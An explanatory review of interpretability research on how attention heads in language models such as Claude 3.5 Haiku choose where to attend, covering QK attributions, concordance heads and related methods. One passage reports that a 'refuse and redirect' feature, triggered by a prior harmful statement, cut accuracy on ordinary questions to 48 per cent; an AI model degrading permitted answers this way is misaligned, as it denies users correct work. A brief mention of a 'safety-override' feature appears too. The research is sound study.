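To test this account of "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the final "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys these heads used to compute their attention scores. They did not change the values the heads copied or the inputs to the rest of the model at "Sally". They then measured how the heads' attention patterns and the model's prediction changed.

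The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. Since the heads could still copy "Sally" whenever they attended to it, the change must have come through attention. This experiment tests the explanation much more directly than the steering experiments by Ameisen and colleagues, which held attention at its original values, so changing the keys would have had no effect.

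The test doesn't show how much each of the two searches contributes. Kamath and colleagues scaled the features to negative values rather than just removing them, so the aunt-or-uncle match counted against "Sally". A strong enough negative contribution could cancel the effect of the search for any name, even if that search had been important. The replacement answers also suggest that other parts of the model still used the current word, "Aunt", to choose a suitable kind of name.

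### Later heads compensate

Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to steer so many heads because other heads compensate for the steered ones. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer that didn't attend to it in the original run may start to. They call this the "hydra head" effect.

To check this, they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, so those heads couldn't shift their attention in response. They then produced the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. This is good evidence for compensation, although they left a detailed study to future work.

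Because other heads can compensate, a head's loading can differ greatly from the effect of removing that head. Suppose one head carries 3 units of a link, and a later head brings in 2 units if the first is removed. The first head's loading is 3, but removing it reduces the total by only 1. The loading still correctly describes the original run, so a small effect from removing one head is weak evidence that its loading was wrong.

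Freezing the other heads brings the test closer to what the loading measures, but it prevents changes that would happen in the real model. Running the test both with and without freezing is more informative, because the difference in results shows how much the other heads compensate.

### Limits of the method

Kamath and colleagues describe their approach as somewhat brute force. It has no automatic way to find the positions where suppressed attention mattered, and it can miss a mechanism when error terms supply much of the input. Their labels for heads describe what the heads do on one prompt, and they don't expect the heads to do only that on other texts.

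Reading one head at a time may be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues had warned of attention superposition, in which a behaviour is spread over several heads and no single QK circuit shows it clearly. The large number of heads in the "Aunt Sally" test is consistent with attention superposition, compensation, or both.

In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that an attribution graph describes one run of a model, not a general algorithm. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Similarly, a graph of "Aunt Sally" can't show how often Haiku uses the same matches when it repeats other names.

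The review reports that several groups reproduced many of the original findings from the basic graphs in small open models, although error terms often blocked the important paths. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and there was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

These replications provide less evidence about attention. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* built a graph for GPT-2 Small on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Many of the graph's features were at the last digits of "1711", but the detailed analysis covered only features at the final position, so it didn't examine how information about the year got there. At the time of the joint review, nobody had reproduced the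 extension to attention in an open model. The evidence for the "Aunt Sally" mechanism came from Anthropic's own study of a model whose weights aren't public.

### Graphs with fixed attention in 2026

Researchers still use the simpler graphs, which hold attention fixed, on new kinds of problem. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied systems that look up documents before answering a question. In Llama-3 8B, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths than those for incorrect answers and depended less on a few dominant nodes. The researchers also increased attention within the question and reduced early attention to the retrieved documents, which raised accuracy from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent on 667 questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages.

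In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on the average activity over each speaker's turn, so that graphs of long conversations have nodes for turns instead of tokens. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B on a recorded 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive text. They traced the repetition to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and traced that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons and AI safety. Predicted link strengths matched the results of interventions less closely as conversations grew longer.

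In the image generator FLUX.1, *DifFRACT* found that the text prompt's share of total link strength fell from 89.9 per cent in the first of four image-making steps to 5.4 per cent in the last. Suppressing the prompt's "cat" features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of the images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

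## Claude 3.5 Haiku judges right and wrong answers

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph showed the right links but not why the heads attended to "Sally". On another prompt from the same study, the features on the source word look much the same whether the model answers "Yes" or "No", but different attention heads carry the links.

### Is a banana yellow?

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku, as a yes-or-no question, whether a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of these two steps.

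They traced both answers backwards. "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. This feature was active only in the yellow prompt. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements, active only in the red prompt.

One step further back, both traces lead to the word "banana", where the strong links come from banana features and more generic ones, such as "nouns after descriptors". The features differ slightly between the prompts, but the differences don't explain why the features lead to "plausible properties" in one case and "discordant statements" in the other. Someone with only a list of linked features couldn't trace the cause any further.

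The head loadings were more informative. One set of heads carried the links in the yellow prompt, and a different set carried them in the red prompt. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance heads and discordance heads. Both kinds can attend from the colour word back to "banana", and their QK attributions have opposite signs:

| Feature pair | Score of concordance heads | Score of discordance heads |
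|---|---|---|
| "yellow" (query) and "banana" (key) | Raises it | Lowers it |
| "red" (query) and "banana" (key) | Lowers it | Raises it |

The two kinds of head also have different OV circuits. When attending to "banana", a concordance head converts the features there into "plausible properties", while a discordance head converts them into "discordant statements".

Suppose a "banana" feature has an activation of 4. Its coupling is 0.5 with "plausible properties" through a concordance head, and 0.5 with "discordant statements" through a discordance head. If the colour is yellow and the two heads' attention weights are 0.6 and 0.05, the feature contributes 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2 to "plausible properties" and 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 to "discordant statements". If the colour is red and the weights are swapped, the contributions swap too, although the source feature and the couplings are the same.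 The colour word affects these heads through their queries, and fixed attention leaves out that influence.

Kamath and colleagues also found a sign of this difference that doesn't depend on features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. If $v$ is an eigenvector of length 1 with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$v^\top W_{QK}\, v = \lambda$$

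so when the same direction $v$ is present at both positions, a positive eigenvalue raises the score and a negative one lowers it. Concordance heads therefore tend to attend to content that resembles the query, and discordance heads to content that differs from it.

This check avoids errors in the SAE, but it is less specific than the QK attributions. "Yellow" and "banana" are different words, so they match in this sense only if their vectors share a direction, perhaps because earlier layers have already added "yellow" to the vector at "banana". Any head that attends to similar content could have mostly positive eigenvalues, whether or not it helps check answers.

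### Changing the colour inside the heads

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation on the yellow prompt by raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Even moderate steering changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This is direct evidence that the colour affects the answer through these heads' attention.

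In further experiments, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to reverse the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads.

They suggest that an answer must meet more conditions to be judged correct than to be judged wrong. Several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from the size of the answer alone. The asymmetry could also have a more mundane cause, such as the model starting out more confident in "No" or the discordance heads writing larger vectors.

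The heads were chosen because they carried the links on this prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how specific their role is. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives a reason for caution. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Copying the heads' activity from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying it from a control question that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.34. The copied activity therefore carried something broader than the instruction to add. A comparable control for the banana prompt would be to swap two features unrelated to colour and check that the answer stays "Yes".

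### The same heads on a sum

A second kind of question, about arithmetic, provides some evidence that the heads' role is more general. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. Kamath and colleagues looked at attention from "23" to the second number in the sum. The same concordance heads attended more when the sum was right, and the same discordance heads when it was wrong.

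The important query-side features, at "23", were for numbers separated by intervals of 5. These features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores when paired with a "5" feature on the key side, and did the reverse when paired with a "6" feature.

Again, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model computed the answer, 23 or 24, and then compared it with the stated one. Instead, the model seems to detect that 18 and 23 belong to a sequence that goes up in fives, so the second number should be 5. This is closer to checking a subtraction than to doing the addition. The evidence is weaker than for the banana because it consists of attention patterns and QK attributions, without the steering that tested the colour features. The model may also have computed the sum even though no clear sign of it was found among the features.

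### Consistency checks in open models

Independent work on smaller models supports the idea that checking an answer can be separate from computing it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models judged short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", some of which contained a wrong number.

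All four models relied on attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which attend strongly between the two statements of the result when their digits match. Other heads attended strongly when the numbers differed, as discordance heads do. This method detects errors only if the solution contradicts itself. When both statements gave the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 12 per cent of prompt pairs correctly. Each pair consisted of a flawed solution and a sound one, and the model tended to call both valid.

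The models could do these sums perfectly when asked for the result. But in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the consistency check happens in the middle layers, and a simple classifier could read the correct result from the residual stream only in higher layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activity from layer 22 into layer 1, which made the result available to the check. By their measure, this improved accuracy on the doubly wrong solutions by around 81 per cent.

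These consistency heads are simpler than Haiku's concordance heads. They compare two copies of a number, whereas "18+5=23" contains the total only once, so Haiku's heads have to respond to a relation between different numbers. The study supports the separation between checking and computing, but it doesn't reproduce the concordance heads.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to combine given numbers into a target. After each attempt, the model writes whether it worked. Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number when an attempt was correct, and disabling as few as three of these stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. Disabling different sets of heads, chosen by other methods, had the same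 effect, so the three are not the whole mechanism. The heads also depend on the target being written in the prompt, so this is another case of comparing copies.

### Finding the right option

In a multiple-choice question, the model has to select an answer from the text rather than approve or reject one. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Their graph traced the answer "B" back to "B" features and a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model selected that option. They investigated manually and found three features that appeared to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features were important.

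Kamath and colleagues describe the hypothesis in four steps:

1. An attention head copies the letter "B" to the position of "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, a query-side feature matches the "correct answer" feature, so a head attends to "1945" and copies the letter from there.
4. This information leads later heads to attend to the original "B".

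The last two steps resemble a process that *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes in DeepMind's Chinchilla model. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct option to the final position, where "correct letter" heads use it to select the label.

In Haiku, a fairly small group of heads carried the links to the answer. Their QK attributions paired "correct answer" features on the key side with the constant bias and features for needing to give a multiple-choice answer on the query side. The bias gives these heads a tendency to attend to correct answers in any context, and the multiple-choice features strengthened that tendency.

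Kamath and colleagues then steered the "correct answer" features on the key side, lowering them on option B and, in two of the tests, raising them on A or C. The model's answer changed with the features, which supports step 3. The tests don't establish exactly where the heads read the letter, because the steered tokens ran from one option's content to the start of the next option's content, and so included the next option's letter. Ameisen and colleagues had also suggested that the model might attach a shared tag to "B" and "1945" and use it to attend directly to the letter.

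Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on the same model with 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered them all correctly, using heads with the same kind of match. When a statement of harmful intent came first, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, even though the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93 per cent of cases. A "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side, paired with "harm detection" features on the key side, was lowering the heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. A "correct answer" feature can therefore be active on the right option without determining the answer, because the attention score adds up the contributions of all the feature pairs.

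Other models also seem to choose options through attention. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found heads in Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 that copy whichever option they attend to, and could steer the choice by changing one direction in the keys. For questions that Llama-3 got wrong when given a misleading passage, they also restored one head's attention pattern from a run without the passage. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47 points, so almost all of the head's effect came from where it attended.

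### When the options come first

A "correct answer" feature can't explain every multiple-choice answer. If the options come before the question, masking prevents the vector at "1945" from depending on the question. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tests this order in Llama 3 models. On a set of easy science questions, the 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 98.6 per cent with the question first and 91.8 per cent with the options first. In all three combinations of model and task it examines, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders.

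The post takes this as evidence that the main mechanism must be something else, but acknowledges that the same heads could take part in two different mechanisms. A list of heads can't show which mechanism is at work, because different feature pairs can make one head attend to the same option. QK attributions for both orders would be a better test.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for two mechanisms in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When a list comes before a request such as "find the fruit", the queries of certain heads encode the criterion, and the heads attend to items that satisfy it. Copying these queries into a prompt with another list and another request made the model choose the item that fitted the copied criterion in 86 per cent of tests. Copying worked poorly when the request came first, because the model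 then relied more on marking each item as a match while reading it, much as a "correct answer" feature would. The Second World War prompt also puts the question first, so the account of Haiku may hold only when the question comes first.

Even in Haiku, these heads may do more than handle multiple choice. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that one of them appears to do something more general on ordinary text.

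### Where the trace stops

Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features on "1945" to two sets of features. One set, at the same position, represents 1945 as the year the war ended. The other, on words in the question, represents the "end of World War 2". Attention heads must have brought information from the question to "1945", but the trace couldn't show how because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

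Error terms also blocked the trace for the scrambled malware request, but this prompt is an ordinary question about a famous date. The trace shows how the model finds an option it has already marked as correct, but omits the step that uses historical knowledge. A head that matches "1945" with the end of the war, as a concordance head matches "yellow" with "banana", could supply that step, but nobody can identify one from this graph.

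## Which pairs of features make a head attend

In Haiku, "yellow" features at the query position and "banana" features at the key position raised the concordance heads' attention scores, but this result describes a single prompt. A general account of a head would list the pairs of query-side and key-side features that make it attend in any text, so that someone could predict its attention in text they haven't traced. Several groups have tried to produce such an account for open models. One obstacle is the number of possible pairs, which is about 268 million per head for an SAE with 16,384 features.

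### Reading pairs from the weights

One part of the QK attribution, a pair's QK coupling $d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n$, depends only on the weights and not on the text. An exploratory analysis in 2024 used these couplings to tabulate the strongest pairs for heads in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one head, many of the strongest pairs matched a feature with itself, such as court proceedings with court proceedings, which would make the head attend to earlier text on the same subject. However, many of the feature labels were poor, and the tables did not account for position.

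Liu and Deng applied the same idea to SAEs throughout Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since an attention weight also depends on the competing scores, they simulated this competition. For a query-side feature $m$, they computed its score $s_{mn}$ with every feature $n$ in the dictionary and applied the softmax to the results:

$$a_{mn} = \frac{e^{s_{mn}}}{\sum_{n'} e^{s_{mn'}}}$$

This is like giving the head a text with one position for every feature in the dictionary, and a query position that contains only feature $m$. Liu and Deng then looked for two kinds of feature, each of which had to meet its threshold in at least one head. A query specialist gives more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention to ten key-side features. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25 per cent of the simulated attention of the ten query-side features that attend to it most. The table gives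 the percentage of features that qualified, averaged over layers.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 0.9 |

A typical specialist has this role in only a few heads. In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. Llama has neither this alternation nor the two-layer pattern in its specialists. The simulation did not use information about which layers were local, so the match is good evidence that it detects something real about the models.

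The evidence that attention-related features peak in the middle layers is weaker. It rests on the average scores before the softmax, which were largest in magnitude in those layers. But the average doesn't affect the softmax's output, so neither Gemma's positive peak nor Llama's negative averages show how strong the attention is. The spread of the scores would be more informative. Removing a query specialist had the largest effect at the shallowest layer tested in each model (layer 5 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama), not in the middle layers.

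They also asked whether the features that steer attention have obvious meanings. They counted a feature as semantic if the words it promotes most are similar to one another. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met this definition. In most Gemma layers, semantic features had somewhat lower attention scores than the others, although the two groups overlapped a lot. Someone who labels features by the words they promote may therefore overlook many that direct attention. In Llama's early layers, features that respond to particular input words could have higher scores than the rest.

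### What the weights leave out

In a real text, a feature that scores highest in the simulation may share its position with others that lower the score. But the simulation is stricter in one way, because a feature has to outscore every other feature in the dictionary, most of which would be inactive on any real text. Liu and Deng suggest that this partly explains Llama's low percentages, because its SAEs have 32,768 features, twice as many as those for Gemma-2-9B.

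Leaving out activations also distorts the size of the scores. Because Liu and Deng normalise each feature's direction on its own, a single feature gets the length of a whole vector. Suppose each feature of a pair actually makes up a fifth of the length of the vector at its position. The simulated score is then 5 × 5 = 25 times too large. If the pair's simulated score is 5 higher than another pair's, its attention weight is 148 times as large, but the true difference would be 0.2, which makes the weight only 1.2 times as large. The simulation may therefore make attention look much more concentrated than it is. Their check on normalisation compared only how features rank, so it would not detect this.

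Liu and Deng also suggest that Llama's percentages may be low because a larger dictionary can split one concept into several features, each with only part of the original score. Their derivation divides a vector into two shorter copies of itself and leaves out normalisation. Normalising each copy would restore it to full length, so the argument works only if the split features point in different directions.

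The experiments on real texts support the choice of features better than the choice of pairs. Removing a specialist or a hub changed attention much more than removing a comparable feature, but the experiments didn't check whether the attention went to the predicted partner. For key hubs, the typical change in average attention from later positions was also small in absolute terms, at most about 0.003. This is partly because the average usually covered 50 to 80 positions, many of which may have been unrelated to the hub.

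One remedy is to combine the weights with statistics about which features are active together, as Ameisen and colleagues did for links between features at the same position. In preliminary results from May 2026, Anthropic tested whether links weighted this way help predict what a feature does. Two features looked almost identical, since both responded to the word "green" and promoted it. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The weighted links explained this difference, since they connected the first feature to features for naming colours and the second to features for writing colour codes such as 00FF00. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

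The researchers then put together ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have an effect. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given the texts that most activated each feature, 0.446 when also given the words that each feature promotes, and 0.355 when the weighted links were added too. In a group of five, the total improvement would move the right feature from an average rank of 2.8 to 2.4. The gain is modest, and ten groups are a small sample.

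These links describe what a feature does to later features, not where a head attends. A similar statistic for attention would have to record how often a query-side feature is active at a later position than a key-side feature in the same text. This would remove pairs that never occur in that order, but it would require running the model, and avoiding that is the main advantage of using weights alone.

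### Training dictionaries on attention patterns

Researchers can also learn the pairs from real attention patterns. A 2024 experiment did this for layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. It used two small dictionaries per layer, one for queries and one for keys, with 2,400 features each. Both took the residual stream as input, and their features had to produce the queries and keys for all 12 heads. Training aimed mainly to reproduce the model's attention patterns, rather than the query and key vectors, accurately.

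The distinction matters because much of what queries and keys contain has no effect on attention. If three key positions have scores of 10, 2 and 0, the first gets more than 0.999 of the weight. Swapping the other two scores changes every weight by less than 0.001, but a dictionary trained to copy the vectors would have to represent the difference. The residual stream also carries information for other layers, and some of it gets into the queries and keys without affecting where the heads attend. In an informal comparison, dictionaries trained to copy the vectors needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the attention patterns nearly as well.

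The researchers next trained a mask to find out which pairs mattered. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, there are about 69 million combinations. The mask could switch off any of them, and training penalised each one it kept. It kept between 25,000 and 51,000, removing more than 99.9 per cent. This figure overstates how sparse the interactions are, because 80 to 95 per cent of the features in each dictionary were never active after training, and removing pairs that include them has no effect. Among the features still in use, the mask removed about 80 to 90 per cent of the pairs.

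When the researchers put the reconstructed patterns back into the model, it predicted text almost as well as before. Their score compares this result with removing the patterns altogether. That removal harms GPT-2 Small less than removing other components does, so a high score is easier to achieve than it sounds.

Some of the pairs are interpretable. One matches months with earlier numbers that could be the day. In another, a query-side feature active on a large share of tokens pairs strongly with a feature for the start-of-text marker in several heads. It may direct heads to the attention sink when their usual function doesn't apply. In layer 10, one pair contributed most to attention to names in both head 10.0 and head 10.7. Earlier work had found that head 10.0 copies names and head 10.7 suppresses them. A list of pairs would therefore not distinguish the two heads, although their OV circuits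 have opposite effects.

Many of the other features were hard to interpret, and the researchers didn't test individual pairs by changing them inside the model. The method may also be hard to scale, because the mask starts from the full table of pairs, which quadruples in size when both dictionaries double.

### Rules for when a feature is active

A correct list of pairs should help predict what a head will write. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a separate SAE on each head's output, then tried to predict when the SAE's features would be active, using three kinds of rule based on the features that the head reads.

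In a skip-gram rule, a key-side feature and a query-side feature together activate an output feature. For example, one output feature in the first layer is active at "then" when "If" came earlier. The "If" feature has a positive QK coupling with the "then" feature, so the head attends from "then" to "If". The "If" feature also has a positive OV coupling with the output feature, so attending to "If" activates the output feature.

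An absence rule describes a word that prevents the output feature from becoming active. Another first-layer feature is usually active at "com" in a web address, because the head attends from there to "://", but "twitter" in the address suppresses it. The QK coupling of "twitter" with "com" is 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://", while its OV coupling with the output feature is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". "Twitter" therefore suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". For example, if "://" has an attention weight of 0.6 and "twitter" then appears with twice that weight before normalization, the weight on "://" falls to 0.6 / 2.2 = 0.27. The link formula holds attention fixed, so it would give "twitter" almost no influence on the output feature.

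A counting rule depends on how often a word appears. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times. An attention sink makes this counting possible. If the sink gets four times the weight of a single "games", one occurrence gets 0.2 of the total attention, two together get 0.33, and four together get 0.5. Without the sink or other competing words, the occurrences would together get all of the attention, however many there were.

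Friedman and colleagues measured how well skip-gram rules work for 100 output features per head. They couldn't try every pair of input features because the SAE that supplies them has 24,576. For each output feature, they took the 100 key-side features with the largest OV coupling to it, and the 100 query-side features with the largest QK coupling to each of those, which left 10,000 pairs. They ranked these pairs either by multiplying the two couplings or by using gradients on a small set of texts to estimate each pair's effect. A list of rules predicts that the output feature is active if any pair on the list occurs in the text in the right order.

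Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's real activations that the rules predict. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking by gradients gave higher recall with fewer rules than ranking by weights, but lower precision. This suggests that using real activations helps to find pairs that matter in practice, but also produces some false positives. Later layers needed more rules, and the rules were less accurate, perhaps because the SAE features there are a poorer basis for rules.

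The test was fairly easy. The positive examples were the texts that activated each feature most, and the negative ones were random texts in which it was inactive. Random texts rarely contain a near miss, such as a web address with "twitter" in it, so the test seldom penalises a rule that is too broad. Friedman and colleagues also set precision to 1 when a list made no positive predictions, which can inflate the scores of short lists.

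Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor, a feature that diverts attention from the matching pair, for more than a quarter of the output features in the first layer and for a larger share in later layers. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average. For first-layer features, they added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of texts, and the output feature weakened with each copy. These results are direct evidence that competition in the softmax matters, and that a list of the pairs that attract attention is incomplete without the pairs that divert it.

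They also warn that the key-side features that attract attention are not necessarily the ones whose content the head moves. For example, an output feature might be active whenever the previous word is an adjective. Positional features would make the head attend to the previous word, and an adjective feature would supply the content. Their search starts from features with a large OV coupling, so it would find the adjective feature but could miss the positional ones. It could also miss the "preceded by Web" feature that Ge and colleagues found in head 5.1, which attracts attention to a token where "M" features supply the content. Each rule also uses only one feature at each position, although the attention score sums many feature pairs, some of which may cancel.

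### Comparing matches with mismatches

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* avoids SAEs altogether. The researchers choose a property that might guide attention and collect many triples of a query $q$, a key $k^+$ that matches it in this property and a key $k^-$ that doesn't. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^\top\right]$$

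Each product $q k^\top$ is a table containing every number in the query multiplied by every number in the key. The diagonal of this table adds up to $q \cdot k$, the attention score before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The diagonal of $\Delta C$ therefore adds up to how much higher this score is, on average, for a matching key than for a mismatched one. If the matching and mismatched keys are alike in all other respects, everything else cancels. Singular value decomposition splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of pairs needed to account for nearly all of $\Delta C$ is its rank, which indicates how many dimensions the head uses to compare the property.

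The first test of the method used a task with a known answer. A single attention head received 16 items, each with two hidden attributes and a label, and a selector with the same attributes as one of the items. The head had to report that item's label. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each attribute as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent both. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that represented the attributes moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the attributes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the correct numbers.

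The next experiments used Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. One tested filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that match a request, such as a request for fruits. In Llama, each of five categories needed only one pair of directions. Swapping the keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional space moved much more attention from items in one category to items in another than the same swap in a random five-dimensional space. Some attention stayed where it was, so these directions don't fully explain why the heads attend to an item.

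In another test, the prompt was a list of objects in boxes, followed by a question about which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the word "jam". Comparing places usually took 2 or 3 dimensions, and comparing words took 9 or 10. Swapping either the place component or the word component moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

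The same directions can show how much of a head's attention score the two cues explain. In the researchers' example, the head relied more on the word than on the place, though this may be because the word component has more dimensions. Some wrong boxes also got points for a cue that should not have matched, an error that would be hard to see in the attention weights. Part of the score came from neither cue. One example can't establish how large this part usually is, but the swaps also suggest that the heads use other information.

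This method's main weakness is that it tests only properties a researcher has chosen, whereas an SAE can reveal a feature that nobody expected. The chosen property also may not match the units the model uses. In the artificial task, the head broke each attribute into smaller independent parts when it had enough dimensions. The two approaches could be combined by multiplying the directions of SAE features by a head's key matrix to see which features supply the direction for fruit.

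### Other ways to divide the score

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) first subtracts the average activity at each position, which separates how a head attends in general from how it responds to a particular text. It then splits the remainder into features from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but uses one set of features for several layers. In an example from a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, one pair of features had a much larger coupling than any other. The work on attention is preliminary, and the rest of the paper concerns MLP layers.

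Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, apply singular value decomposition to $W_{QK}$, which gives each head a fixed set of paired directions for all texts. For each prompt, they remove what earlier components wrote along these directions, piece by piece, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They recalculate the softmax after each removal, so the method accounts for competition between positions. Using descriptions written by a language model, they judged 63 per cent of the pieces interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 Small used different pieces depending on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M was more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Across versions of the task in four languages, the models reused many of the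 same components, but the information that made the heads attend was often specific to the language.

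## "The opposite of large" in a model with sparse attention

The methods described so far are ways to find a simpler description of a model's attention without changing the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the model until most of its attention weights were exactly zero. In one test, they prompted GPT-2 for the opposite of "large", similar to a prompt that Kamath and colleagues had already traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

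### From "small" to "large" in Haiku

Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" (French for "The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". An earlier graph with fixed attention linked features for the concept "small" to features for the concept "large", but didn't show what turned one into the other. The researchers suspected "opposite heads", which would reverse the meaning of whatever they copy. They couldn't tell from the graph whether such heads exist or what would make them act on this prompt.

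Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried the small-to-large links. Their QK attributions involved "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku became much less likely to name the opposite and began to predict "petit" or similar words such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. These results suggest that the idea of smallness still reached the end of the prompt by other routes, and that the heads normally reverse it.

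The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* gives separate evidence for such heads in open models. It reports a search through 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, using 54 pairs of opposites. The test passes each word's vector through a head's OV circuit and checks which of the 108 words the result promotes most. The best head in Pythia-1B picked the opposite slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. Some of its errors were near misses, such as "soft" for "loud". Eleven of the 13 models appeared to have such a head. In most of these heads, the largest eigenvalues of the OV matrix were negative, which would mean that the head flips certain directions, but an attempt to manipulate those directions was inconclusive.

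When heads were removed one at a time, the head with the best score had the largest effect on predicting opposites in only two of the four models tested. The OV circuit alone also can't show when such a head attends, whereas the QK attributions in Haiku do.

### Gates on query-key pairs

A softmax never produces an exact zero, so even a head with an obvious target copies a little from every position. Draye and colleagues add a gate $G_{ij}$ to each query-key pair. The gate is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the model draws it at random with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

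$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gate opens 99.3 per cent of the time if the dot product is 5, and 0.7 per cent of the time if it is −5. The rest of the head is unchanged, so the retrained model can start from the original's weights.

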